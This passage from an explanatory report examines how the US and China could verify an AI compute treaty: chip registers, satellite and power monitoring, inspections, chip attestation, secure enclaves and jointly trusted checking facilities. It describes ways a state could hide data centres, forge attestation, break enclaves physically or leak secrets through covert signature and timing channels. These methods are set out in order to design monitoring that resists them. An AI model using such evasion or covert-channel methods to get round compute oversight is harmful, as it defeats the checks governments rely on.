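
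These tools check less than a treaty would require. The American government wants to know that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China. Under a mutual declaration, it would want to know that a chip in Guizhou is still in Guizhou, which would take timing computers inside China that both sides trusted. China would want the same for chips in Texas, but Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies. Beijing is also unlikely to accept an American company's software as neutral. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking functions and back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied having built any.

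### Counting chips before they reach a data centre

Even a perfect check of the declared chips would not reveal a warehouse left off the list. One way to estimate how many chips are missing is to add up those the state has made and imported, subtract those it has exported or destroyed, and compare the result with its declaration. If the result is a million and the state has declared 800,000, it would need to explain the other 200,000. Nuclear inspectors do similar calculations with uranium and plutonium.

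Few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and a handful of plants use them. Three companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and specialised packaging plants join the two. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and number of printing machines.

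An estimate based on the machines alone would be rough. For example, a plant that processes 5,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, starts 3.6 million chips a year, but many come out defective. If inspectors know only that 30% to 60% of the chips work, the plant could be making anywhere from 1.08 million to 2.16 million working chips a year.

Counting memory narrows the estimate. If each AI chip needs six stacks of memory, and the country made or bought 7.2 million stacks that year, it can have finished at most 1.2 million chips, unless it had stockpiled memory from earlier years. The estimate now runs from 1.08 to 1.2 million. That still leaves an uncertainty of 120,000 chips, fifteen times the 8,000 that would be enough to train a model on the scale of 2024's largest.

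Supply-chain records can also name the wrong customer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC keeps excellent records of what it makes, but it was wrong about who was buying some of its processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that more than two million of these dies had gone to Huawei through shell companies, despite US sanctions. Huawei's leading AI processor used two dies.

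Customs and financial records can expose such routes. The reporters who traced Aivres's exports read thousands of shipping records, company documents and supply contracts, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better. But the reporters published in September 2026, more than two years after the first shipment. A state that wants warning before its rival gains an advantage needs to know sooner.

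Old chips are also hard to count, because millions were in use before anyone proposed a register and some have changed hands several times. A state could falsely report that working chips had been scrapped, so inspectors would want to watch the destruction of any large batch.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

An AI chip, including its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, enough to spot specialised cooling units, and that infrared cameras can detect the heat.

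In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published thermal images taken from an aircraft over the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They showed at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. But the group knew where to look and could fly over the site. A state would usually have to photograph a rival's territory from orbit, where images are less detailed and clouds get in the way.

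Detection gets harder as the site gets smaller. The 8,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 12 megawatts, while a single electric furnace in a steelworks can draw 100. From above, a building that uses 12 megawatts could be an ordinary factory or a data centre full of bank records. Wasil and colleagues accept that a state could disguise a data centre as some other heavy user of power, put it underground or split the chips among several smaller sites. Chips split this way would still be useful, though training a single large model on them would be slower.

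Electricity records would help to sort the candidates. A state could get them by spying on the grid, or an agreement could require meters on it. Economists already compare China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the official figures are plausible. According to Wasil and colleagues, someone who knows how much energy reaches a data centre can reasonably estimate how much computing it does, but coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

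How quickly a state can find a hidden cluster matters as well as how large the cluster is. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. This left time for diplomacy, because the plant didn't start enriching until more than two years later. But xAI took 122 days to turn a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a working cluster of 100,000 chips. If a state could do the same in secret, analysts who photographed every industrial area twice a year might not see the cluster until after training had begun.

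### People who know

A hidden data centre needs people to build it, wire it and keep it running, and any of them might reveal it. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In 2016, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds helped bring about a $415 million settlement and shared $83 million.

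A technician who reported a secret Chinese or American cluster would be exposing their own government to its main rival, whereas the SEC's informants reported a company to their own government. The technician's government would likely treat this as espionage, with penalties that no reward could make up for. A treaty could oblige both states to protect people who report to a joint body, but a state willing to hide a data centre might also break that promise. Whistleblowing probably works better against a company that hides chips from its own government than against a government that hides them.

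Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined state could stop its employees from contacting anyone, so they suggest regular in-person interviews. These give all staff a reason to be alone with an inspector, so no one stands out by asking for a meeting. Inspectors can also compare the answers with each other and with the register. If the purchasing manager remembers ordering cooling equipment for five halls and the register lists four, inspectors can ask about the fifth.

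Finally, a state can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking, as both governments surely do already. But an agency may let a breach go unchallenged rather than expose a source. Intelligence may be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

Eight of the ten methods are directly relevant to counting chips. The other two, inspecting AI developers and having chips report forbidden use, deal mainly with what the chips are doing.

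| Method | What it could show | Needs the rival's consent? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings, cooling units, heat | No | Disguise, underground sites, many small sites |
| Energy monitoring | Sites that use more power than they should | Only for meters | Private power supplies, other heavy users nearby |
| Customs data | Imports larger than the declared stock | No | Domestic production, older chips |
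| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of chips and equipment | No | Shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything an insider knows | No | Fear, loyalty, small teams |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Yes | Hidden hardware, false records |
| Chip-plant inspections | The most a plant could have made | Yes | Undeclared plants, unknown defect rates |
| Location tracking | The country a chip is in | Yes, and the chipmaker's | Altered chips, chips with no connection |

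Wasil and colleagues hope that each method will cover the gaps in the others. Suppose that over a year satellites have a 40% chance of noticing a hidden site, power data 20%, trade and financial records 30%, and insiders and spies 40%. If these chances are independent, the site escapes all four methods with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 20%. But they are not fully independent, because a state could lower all four at once by building a small site on a military base, with its own power supply and a loyal staff. The 80% chance of detection therefore fits a careless state better than a careful one.

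Inspectors have to enter a suspicious building to confirm a breach, so an agreement needs to let them inspect undeclared sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request such inspections, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years. Demanding entry is a public accusation, and if the building turns out to be a bank's data center, the accuser is embarrassed and the other side has a grievance. Two rivals might do better with a small annual quota of inspections that neither has to justify.

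### Chinese chips and American export rules

US export controls make it harder to get an honest count. A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get US licences for the most advanced chips (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). It also restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Beijing called this "typical economic coercion" and promised to protect its interests (state news agency Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

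Licences would also help Washington count the capacity that Chinese companies rent in those five countries, because applications should show where chips are going and who will use them. But only Washington would have this information, and Chinese companies that lose their rented chips have more reason to use smuggled ones or buy from Chinese makers.

Smuggled chips complicate a declaration. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers with the company's chips are being smuggled into China. If China listed those chips with their serial numbers, American investigators could look up who first bought each one and trace how it reached China. Leaving them out would make China's first declaration false. The United States could promise not to use the declaration to enforce its export controls, as in a tax amnesty, but Congress seems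 unlikely to agree while it prepares to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The share of China's stock that outsiders can count is probably shrinking. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to Chinese customers, but it has stopped selling the H200, the best model it could sell there under licence. More of the new supply will come from Chinese plants, which no foreign inspector visits. In June 2025, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if that estimate was right, it was a poor guide to the total stock, given the two million dies Huawei had already obtained from TSMC.

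The MATCH Act, another bill in the defence package, would restrict the sale of chipmaking machines to China and require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted ones there. Service engineers know where a machine is and roughly how heavily the plant uses it. If the law kept them away, it might slow Chinese production, but it would also make that production even harder for outsiders to estimate.

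### What a count gives away

None of these checks, such as reading serial numbers, reveals a model's weights, training code or data, and the operator can cover screens and cabling before an inspector visits. On the leak scale, a national chip total is grade 2, and a list of sites and their chip counts is closer to grade 3.

If the two countries exchanged chip totals, China would reveal more than the United States. China's total would show Washington how well its export controls are working, while analysts can already estimate the American total from sales and spending figures that Nvidia and the big cloud companies publish. Inspections of chip plants would also reveal defect rates, which manufacturers guard closely.

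Locations are even more sensitive. Large commercial data centres are easy to see from space, and their owners often advertise them, but a list that ranks every site by its number of chips could serve as a target list in a war. It would also include military sites that the rival may not know about.

A state could use hashes to hide part of the list. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way for a country to declare its nuclear weapons without revealing them all at once, and a chip register could work similarly. The state would hand over the total and a hash of each entry, with a random number mixed in as in the incident log. Inspectors would draw 300 hashes, and the state would reveal only those entries, which it couldn't change after handing over the hashes.

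This wouldn't protect large sites. If 800,000 chips sit in 40 equal sites, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include chips from every site. A military site with 800 chips would have a 74% chance of staying out of the first sample, but only a 22% chance of staying out of all of the first five. The two sides could keep its address secret for longer by letting the state unplug a chip that inspectors have drawn and bring it to an agreed place. Inspectors would then know that the chip exists, but they couldn't look for unlisted chips in the racks around it.

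## Could AI chips report their own use in a form a rival would believe?

An inspector who has matched 300 serial numbers in a data centre knows that the chips exist, but not whether they are forecasting the weather or training a new model. If the chips recorded their own work, a state could promise to report how it uses its computing power as well as how much it has. Its rival would then have to check that every declared chip did the work in its record and nothing else.

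Baker and colleagues think records that chips keep of their own use could eventually leave smaller margins of error than other methods, which must infer from outside what a chip is doing. Current AI chips can already produce signed statements about the software they run, a feature called attestation. These statements fall well short of a record of use, and a rival would have good reasons to doubt them.

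### How a chip identifies its software

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key, which is a long number, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

Nvidia publishes few details of its system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on the H100, an AI chip from 2022.

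1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key, different for every chip and impossible to change afterwards. Nvidia signs a certificate to confirm that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it first runs code that is fixed in the silicon. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the next layer of software and takes its hash before running it, and the process repeats for the layers above. The chip combines its secret key with some of these hashes to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
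3. The Chinese inspectors send the chip a long random number. The chip returns a signed report that includes the number, so the owner can't pass off an old report as a new one. The report also has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of software or a setting.
4. The inspectors check the signature, then the certificate behind it, and so on up a chain that ends at Nvidia's own root certificate. They ask an Nvidia server whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates, and they compare the hashes with Nvidia's list of correct values. If even one hash is wrong, the chip fails.

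### What a secure enclave adds

Attestation identifies the software that started on a machine. A secure enclave is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering that software's work as it runs. Cloud companies sell this protection as confidential computing. A bank, for example, might use it to run an AI model on rented chips without letting the cloud company see the bank's customer data.

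On Nvidia's current systems, the enclave covers the AI chip and part of an ordinary processor. The hardware encrypts data that passes between the two, and between AI chips in the same machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The AI chip releases the encryption keys only after it has passed attestation.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured how much running in an enclave slows Nvidia's B300 chip. The basic arithmetic of AI ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but a system answering users' questions handled 13–27% less work, mainly because of the encrypted traffic between the processor and the AI chip. Changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test, so the slowdown probably would not stop a treaty from using enclaves. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing,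 and most of their figures come from single runs.

The number of chips is a bigger obstacle. The B300 system allows enclaves of up to eight AI chips, while training a leading model takes thousands. Attestation also doesn't yet cover the software that controls how the chips connect, so a remote inspector couldn't confirm how the owner had connected them.

Confidential computing is also the technology behind Harack's idea of running an agreed test on private data. But companies built it for customers who want to protect their data from the machine's owner. Under a treaty, the declaring state would control both the machine and the data, and the rival would need to know that the state hadn't falsified the result.

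### The certificate a treaty would need

The hashes in an attestation report identify the software a laboratory started, but not what the computation was for. If a laboratory used the same software to train a small model of proteins and later a large chatbot, both reports could contain the same hashes.

A treaty would need something like a signed receipt for each job, which Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate. One might read: "Certificate 307. Training. 8,000 chips, 1 to 30 March. 8.3 × 10^24 operations." It would also include hashes of the model's weights at the start and end of the run. If the laboratory later released a model whose weights matched the second hash, inspectors would know which training run had produced it.

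The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the chip's own low-level software can access them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. Another proposal would spread 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, using about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that the circuits could stay that small with proper protection against physical attack.

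Establishing what kind of job the chips did is harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer should label each job as training or inference and mark where the weights, training data and users' questions sit in memory. Software that the owner can't remove would then test the labels. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their adjustments to the weights, and the main output to leave the cluster is the finished weights. A cheating developer might disguise the weights as something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem.

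Inspectors would also need every certificate. An incident log depends on someone writing each entry, but a chip could issue certificates automatically and count them in storage its owner can't rewrite. If certificates 306 and 308 arrived without 307, inspectors would ask for it. This works only if the reporting software stays in place all month, and attestation normally confirms only what is running at start-up. Baker and colleagues propose making the software impossible to switch off, or requesting attestation at random times.

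Certificates also cover only the chips that issue them, which leaves out undeclared data centres and older chips without the necessary security features.

### How long it would take

Ansari sorts 20 kinds of hardware control into four grades of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. The kind of attestation that cloud companies already sell is rated near-term. Attestation that could withstand a hostile state, tamper-resistant operation counters and enclave reports on what a job did are all rated "requires R&D", by which Ansari means technically plausible but without a working prototype.

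Ansari's April 2026 assessment rests partly on enclaves being limited to a single AI chip. That became out of date a month later, when the B300 results extended them to eight, but eight is still far fewer than the thousands of chips in a training cluster.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more companies and countries may be making advanced chips, which would make it harder to get the features into all of those chips.

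Proposals for AI treaties include on-site inspectors more often than on-chip verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included inspectors and four included on-chip verification. The count of four may be slightly low because it leaves out Wasil and colleagues, who suggested having chips report forbidden use.

### Keys under a rival's jurisdiction

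In the Texas example, the Chinese inspectors depend on Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia certifies the chip's key, signs its software, publishes the correct hashes and decides which certificates to withdraw. This makes Nvidia what engineers call the root of trust, the part of a system that everyone has to trust because nothing else can check it. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington might order or persuade it to certify a false key or sign software that gives false reports.

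The maker keeps this power after the sale. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the company signs new versions of the components that attestation relies on, and everyone concerned has to install them.

If the chip were in China, the United States would have less reason to fear a forged report from Nvidia, but China would have more reason to fear a back door, a hidden function that lets someone spy on the chip or control it. Baker and colleagues note that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei has built or announced its own confidential computing, but to rely on it, American inspectors would have to accept keys issued by a company under Beijing's jurisdiction.

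| Chip and location | Checking state | Could the declaring state press the maker to forge reports? | Could the checking state press the maker to spy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip in Texas | China | Yes | Unlikely |
| Nvidia chip in Guizhou | United States | Unlikely | Yes |
| Huawei chip in Guizhou | United States | Yes | Unlikely |

In every row of the table, someone has reason to distrust the maker. A chipmaker that both governments trusted would solve this, but no company that makes leading AI chips is obviously neutral.

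### The owner has the chip

The declaring state also has the chip in its own building, where it can open the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke enclave protections on Intel and AMD processors. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan to provide a fix.

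These answers are reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, since the company has much less to gain from taking its own servers apart than a government that wanted to hide a training run. Nvidia's enclaves depend on an enclave in the ordinary processor, so they inherit its weaknesses. Gu and colleagues also treat sophisticated physical attacks on the AI chip itself as out of scope.

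Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Someone who stole a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location, and could presumably produce false workload certificates too.

It is less clear how far a state could take this. Ansari argues that physically altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a government, and considers a back door added during design or manufacturing the greater danger because it would affect a whole production run. That seems right for chips bought abroad. Such a back door seems more worrying in a state's own chips, since the state could ask its manufacturer for help.

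The connection to the chip is another weak point. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a common method of connecting to enclaves confirms which software is at the other end but not which server is running it (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none solved the problem. Inspectors could avoid it by plugging their own equipment into the machine, but they would have to be there in person.

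Flaws are common in this technology even without a hostile owner. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD products of this kind. Security experts told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products.

### Open designs and dissected chips

One remedy is to publish the design of the circuits that handle keys and reports, so that both states can check it for flaws and back doors. Open-source designs for such circuits already exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and proposes open hardware in a secure housing. One version would not require anyone to trust the inside of the AI chip.

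A published design helps only if the chips match it. A laboratory can check this by stripping a chip one layer at a time, photographing each layer under an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip and is slow, since a modern chip can have 100 layers. To speed it up, Baker and colleagues suggest working on several copies at once, exposing a different layer on each, and scanning only the security circuits.

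As with missing chips, if 1% of the stock had a back door, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one affected chip. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million, plus the laboratory work and any extra copies. If every chip had the back door, examining one would be enough, provided the laboratory recognised it. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open problem. Even with a perfect match, inspectors would still have to show that the design itself contained no back door.

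The US government would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors examine Nvidia's latest chip under a microscope. Scanning only the security circuits would limit what they learned. Baker and colleagues add that spies have reportedly already stolen much of the leading chip companies' intellectual property, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems.

The two governments could also take over some of the maker's authority. Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the maker's keys and letting the government doing the checking approve the system software. Requiring both governments to sign each new version would be easier to accept, but either could then block an urgent repair. Some start-up code is permanently fixed in the chip, so a flaw in it could not be fixed.

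### Tamper-evident housings and old chips

Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use, but does not have to be tamper-proof. A state that attacked its own chips would then leave signs that someone could find later. Chips could sit in sealed housings, with a random sample open to inspection and an agreed procedure for repairs.

Some designs would destroy the chip's keys or permanently disable the chip when someone broke in. That is stronger protection, but a false alarm could ruin an expensive chip. Manufacturers are starting to build more physical protection into some products. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports on one such effort, though it appears to concern AMD's Versal adaptable chips, not its AI accelerators.

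Better security in new chips won't help with the millions already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Replacing them all at the same price would cost about $600 billion. States would probably wait for old chips to wear out and meanwhile rely on inspectors or on devices outside the chips.

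The new features will also age. In October 2026, Intel announced that its next generation of server processors would be the last to include SGX, one of its two enclave technologies. It had brought SGX to mainstream servers only five years earlier. Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. An arms control agreement can last for decades, so negotiators would need to plan for several generations of hardware.

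### What the record gives away

If everything worked, a rival would receive hashes and totals. A single total for all the operations a state performed in a quarter would be grade 2 on the leak scale. A dated certificate for every job would be grade 3, because it would show when each training run began, how large it was and how many attempts failed. The hashes would also let the rival follow one model from job to job. To reveal less, the software could check whether the state had kept the agreed rule and report only the result, which would be grade 1.

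The reporting software needs access to the weights, code and data to check that a job is what the developer says it is, so a rival that compromised the software could reach grade 4 secrets.

Keeping the certificates short would protect the weights. At 1,000 bytes a day, sending out a terabyte would take more than two million years. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes and would fit in a single certificate. The declaring state would therefore want to recalculate every hash and inspect every field before passing on a certificate.

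Some proposals would also have the chips enforce the rules, by slowing down or stopping unless they regularly received approval. Even a hidden data centre would then eventually become useless. This would close the largest gap in the certificates, but it would also give a rival a way to shut down hospitals, banks and military systems that ran on the same chips. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip stopped would reduce that danger. Ansari still expects strong resistance from countries that import their chips, because the few states that produce them would hold the power to switch them off.

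## How could two rivals trust the same checking equipment?

Two governments could check compliance using a small computer cluster kept apart from the AI chips that do the everyday work, instead of relying on what those chips report about themselves. They would bring the cluster a few of the declaring state's files, and it would test whether the files comply with the agreement and release only the answer. Both governments would still need to trust the cluster, but not every AI chip in the country.

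If American inspectors bring the computers to a data centre in Guizhou, Chinese officials will worry that the machines will smuggle out the weights. If China supplies the computers, the Americans will worry that China has rigged them to pass every file. Making the chips together may not help. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of one such facility, explains that each side would suspect the other's spies of tampering with the chips.

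In nuclear arms control, the host "certifies" an instrument once satisfied that it leaks no secrets, and the inspectors "authenticate" it once satisfied that its readings are genuine. These aims conflict because the easiest way to authenticate an instrument is to look at its raw measurements, which contain the secrets.

### Red and green lights

An inspector can check that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring the radiation that comes out. But a detailed measurement would also reveal parts of the warhead's design. The usual remedy is an information barrier, a shielded box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

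In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that tested a plutonium weapon component for six properties, such as whether the plutonium weighed more than a set amount. The visitors saw only pass/fail lights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes two other designs. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect fully, while TRIS uses custom hardware to do a single comparison.

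Rivals can more easily accept checking equipment that they design together. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists jointly built an information barrier, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain could not tell it how they are made. They practised on harmless radioactive sources so that a mistake would not reveal a secret.

Even with an agreed design, someone could alter an individual box, so inspectors choose at random. Suppose the host builds 20 boxes to that design. The inspectors pick five to take apart at home and one of the remaining 15 to use. If the host has rigged three of the 20, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the five is rigged, and only an 8% chance that the inspectors miss all three and then use a rigged one. Rigging more or fewer boxes doesn't improve the host's odds. The method assumes that the inspectors' laboratory can recognise a rigged box.

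Rivals are more likely to trust checking equipment built from simple electronics. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier for warhead inspections based on the 6502, a processor from 1975. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under a microscope, and nobody in 1975 had a reason to sabotage it for a warhead inspection. But a 6502 can't run a leading AI model. To repeat AI work in a reasonable time, a checking facility needs chips of roughly the same class as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

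### Who supplies the computers

Baker and colleagues propose a room within a room. The checking state supplies, guards and operates the computers in the inner room, so it can trust their results. The declaring state controls the outer room. It blocks radio signals, limits what goes out on the cables, supervises the operators and makes sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Bribery could defeat these precautions, but the declaring state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

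*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, proposes that the two states jointly build, maintain and secure a neutral data centre. The declaring state would send encrypted files there, and neither government would have access to the other's data. The report leaves the location to negotiators because the location affects how easily one state could leave the agreement and take the equipment.

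In Cankaya's design, the declaring state, the checking state and a third party would each bring their own computers instead of sharing them, and each would use different hardware and software. All three clusters would sit inside the declaring state's data centre, cut off from other networks, and no answer would leave unless the three clusters' results matched. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published the design as a working paper in June 2026.

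This seems the most promising of the three for real enemies, because each government has to trust only its own computers. Its weakness is that if every large data centre needed its own facility, the declaring state would have to guard many rooms full of foreign machines. Using fewer facilities would mean sending sensitive files between sites, which Cankaya wants to avoid even when the files are encrypted.

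### From challenge to verdict

During normal operation, network taps send the checking state only hashes of the data passing in and out of the declared chips. Months later, the inspectors can ask to have some of that data tested. In Guizhou, a test under Cankaya's design would go roughly like this:

1. The American inspectors choose some hashes at random and send their choice into the facility through a data diode, a link that carries signals in one direction only.
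2. The Chinese operators supply the data behind those hashes, along with the model and the records needed to repeat the work. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input.
3. Each cluster hashes the data again to confirm that it is the data from that day.
4. Each cluster re-runs the computation, compares its result with the recorded one, and applies the agreed rule, for example that the model must be on an approved list.
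5. If the clusters agree, the verdict leaves through a link that both governments can read.

The only components both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as the splitters and diodes. The most basic splitter is made of glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can check it under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

If the files pass, only the hashes that the inspectors asked about need to be released. If they fail, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. China could program its own cluster to report a different result when a verdict is unwelcome, but that would only block the verdict's release and trigger an investigation. China could not produce a false pass unless the American and third-party clusters also passed the file.

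The facility tests only what the declaring state has recorded. It cannot detect a hidden data centre, and a correct verdict on a file gives little assurance if the hashes cover only part of what the chips did.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Comparing results is difficult because rounding can make two computers disagree even when nobody has cheated. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. An AI model does vast numbers of such additions, and their order depends on how the operator has spread the work across chips.

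Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the order of the calculations, such as the chip model, the software versions and how the operator divided the work. Only the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) keeps changing while a model is answering users. A different kind of chip can then use the records to imitate the original arithmetic and get an identical result. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, but the imitation software is not yet efficient.

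The facility can even do the heavy computation on fast chips that nobody trusts. A small, trusted computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the answer that the declaring state has claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't simply copy that answer.

One critic of the draft objected that exact repetition would require laboratories to freeze their entire software stack or recheck it after every update, which would encourage them to move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that the software for running models mostly gives repeatable results already. The critic accepted this for inference but still thought the problem much harder for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

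False alarms are another difficulty. If a facility checks 1,000 computations a day and a hardware fault spoils one in 100,000, an honest state will fail a check about every 100 days. A dishonest state could try to pass off a real breach as one of these faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate before the agreement starts and to agree in advance on how to investigate failures, but doesn't specify the procedure. The critic considers this the weakest part of the plan. That seems right, because even if better engineering makes faults rarer, the governments still have to decide how many to accept.

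### Machines that have seen secrets

Once an American computer has held Chinese weights, China can't let it return to the United States. The inspectors therefore have to do their most thorough examination before the test, on spare machines from the same batch, as with the warhead instruments. Afterward, they can examine the used machine only inside the facility, under Chinese supervision.

The declaring state could wipe the machine between tests. One method is to fill the memory with random data and then request pieces of it back, which shows that no room remains for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

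Destroying the machines is safer. Cankaya thinks a facility might need only three server racks. If each rack held 72 chips, at $50,000 per chip including the servers, scrapping all three would cost about $11 million. The two governments could afford that at the end of an agreement, but not after every test.

### How much could leak out

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit, so even if someone rigged the verdicts to leak the weights, leaking them all would take about 22 million years at a thousand verdicts a day. A hidden link carrying a gigabit a second would take a little over two hours.

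The declaring state should worry much more about hidden channels than about the verdicts. The machines might, for example, send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya argues that keeping such channels in a data centre below about a kilobit a second is much more achievable than removing them. At that rate, the weights would take about 250 years to leak.

However, some secrets are much smaller than the weights. An encryption key is often 256 bits long, so it would leak in about a quarter of a second at that rate, or in six hours at a thousand rigged verdicts a day. A rival that had already copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. This is a good reason not to send encrypted files to a shared site, which the Oxford plan would do. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the facility could matter, because its computers also handle training data and customers' messages.

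Arms controllers encountered a hidden channel of this kind in 1978. The United States was considering sensors that would let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The sensors' messages needed digital signatures to show that they weren't forged. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that a signature could also carry a hidden message. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify any one of the silos, since ten bits can take 1,024 different values.

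The verdict from a checking facility would probably need a digital signature too. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, which leaves far more room for hidden data than the verdict itself. Some types allow only one valid signature for each verdict, which would leave no room for hidden data in the signature.

If a machine can release its verdict during any one of 1,024 seconds, the timing can convey another ten bits. In Cankaya's design, the declaring state prevents this by relaying messages through its own equipment, in batches or at random times. The checking state gets a copy of what went out to confirm that nobody changed it. A checking state could also leak one bit each time it made its cluster fail on purpose, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults.

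An honest verdict can also reveal a lot. If inspectors could ask whether a training run exceeded any number of operations they chose, they could halve the remaining range with each question and find the run's size to within a thousandth of the original range after ten answers. Ten answers about a single limit fixed by the treaty would reveal much less. But even one yes-or-no answer is valuable to a rival if it reveals that a model has passed a test of breaking into military networks. A verdict is grade 1 on the leak scale because of its form, so governments would still need to consider what the answer to each question would reveal.

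### A small checking computer beside every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put some of the facility's work inside each server. A small, separate processor in the same secure housing as the AI chip would monitor the data going in and out and check it against the declared work. Earlier versions could also block forbidden work. The guarantees are "flexible" because the states could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

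MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart points out that the small processor has a much simpler task than the AI chip, so it might be easier to secure. It would also run continuously, while a checking facility tests samples afterwards.

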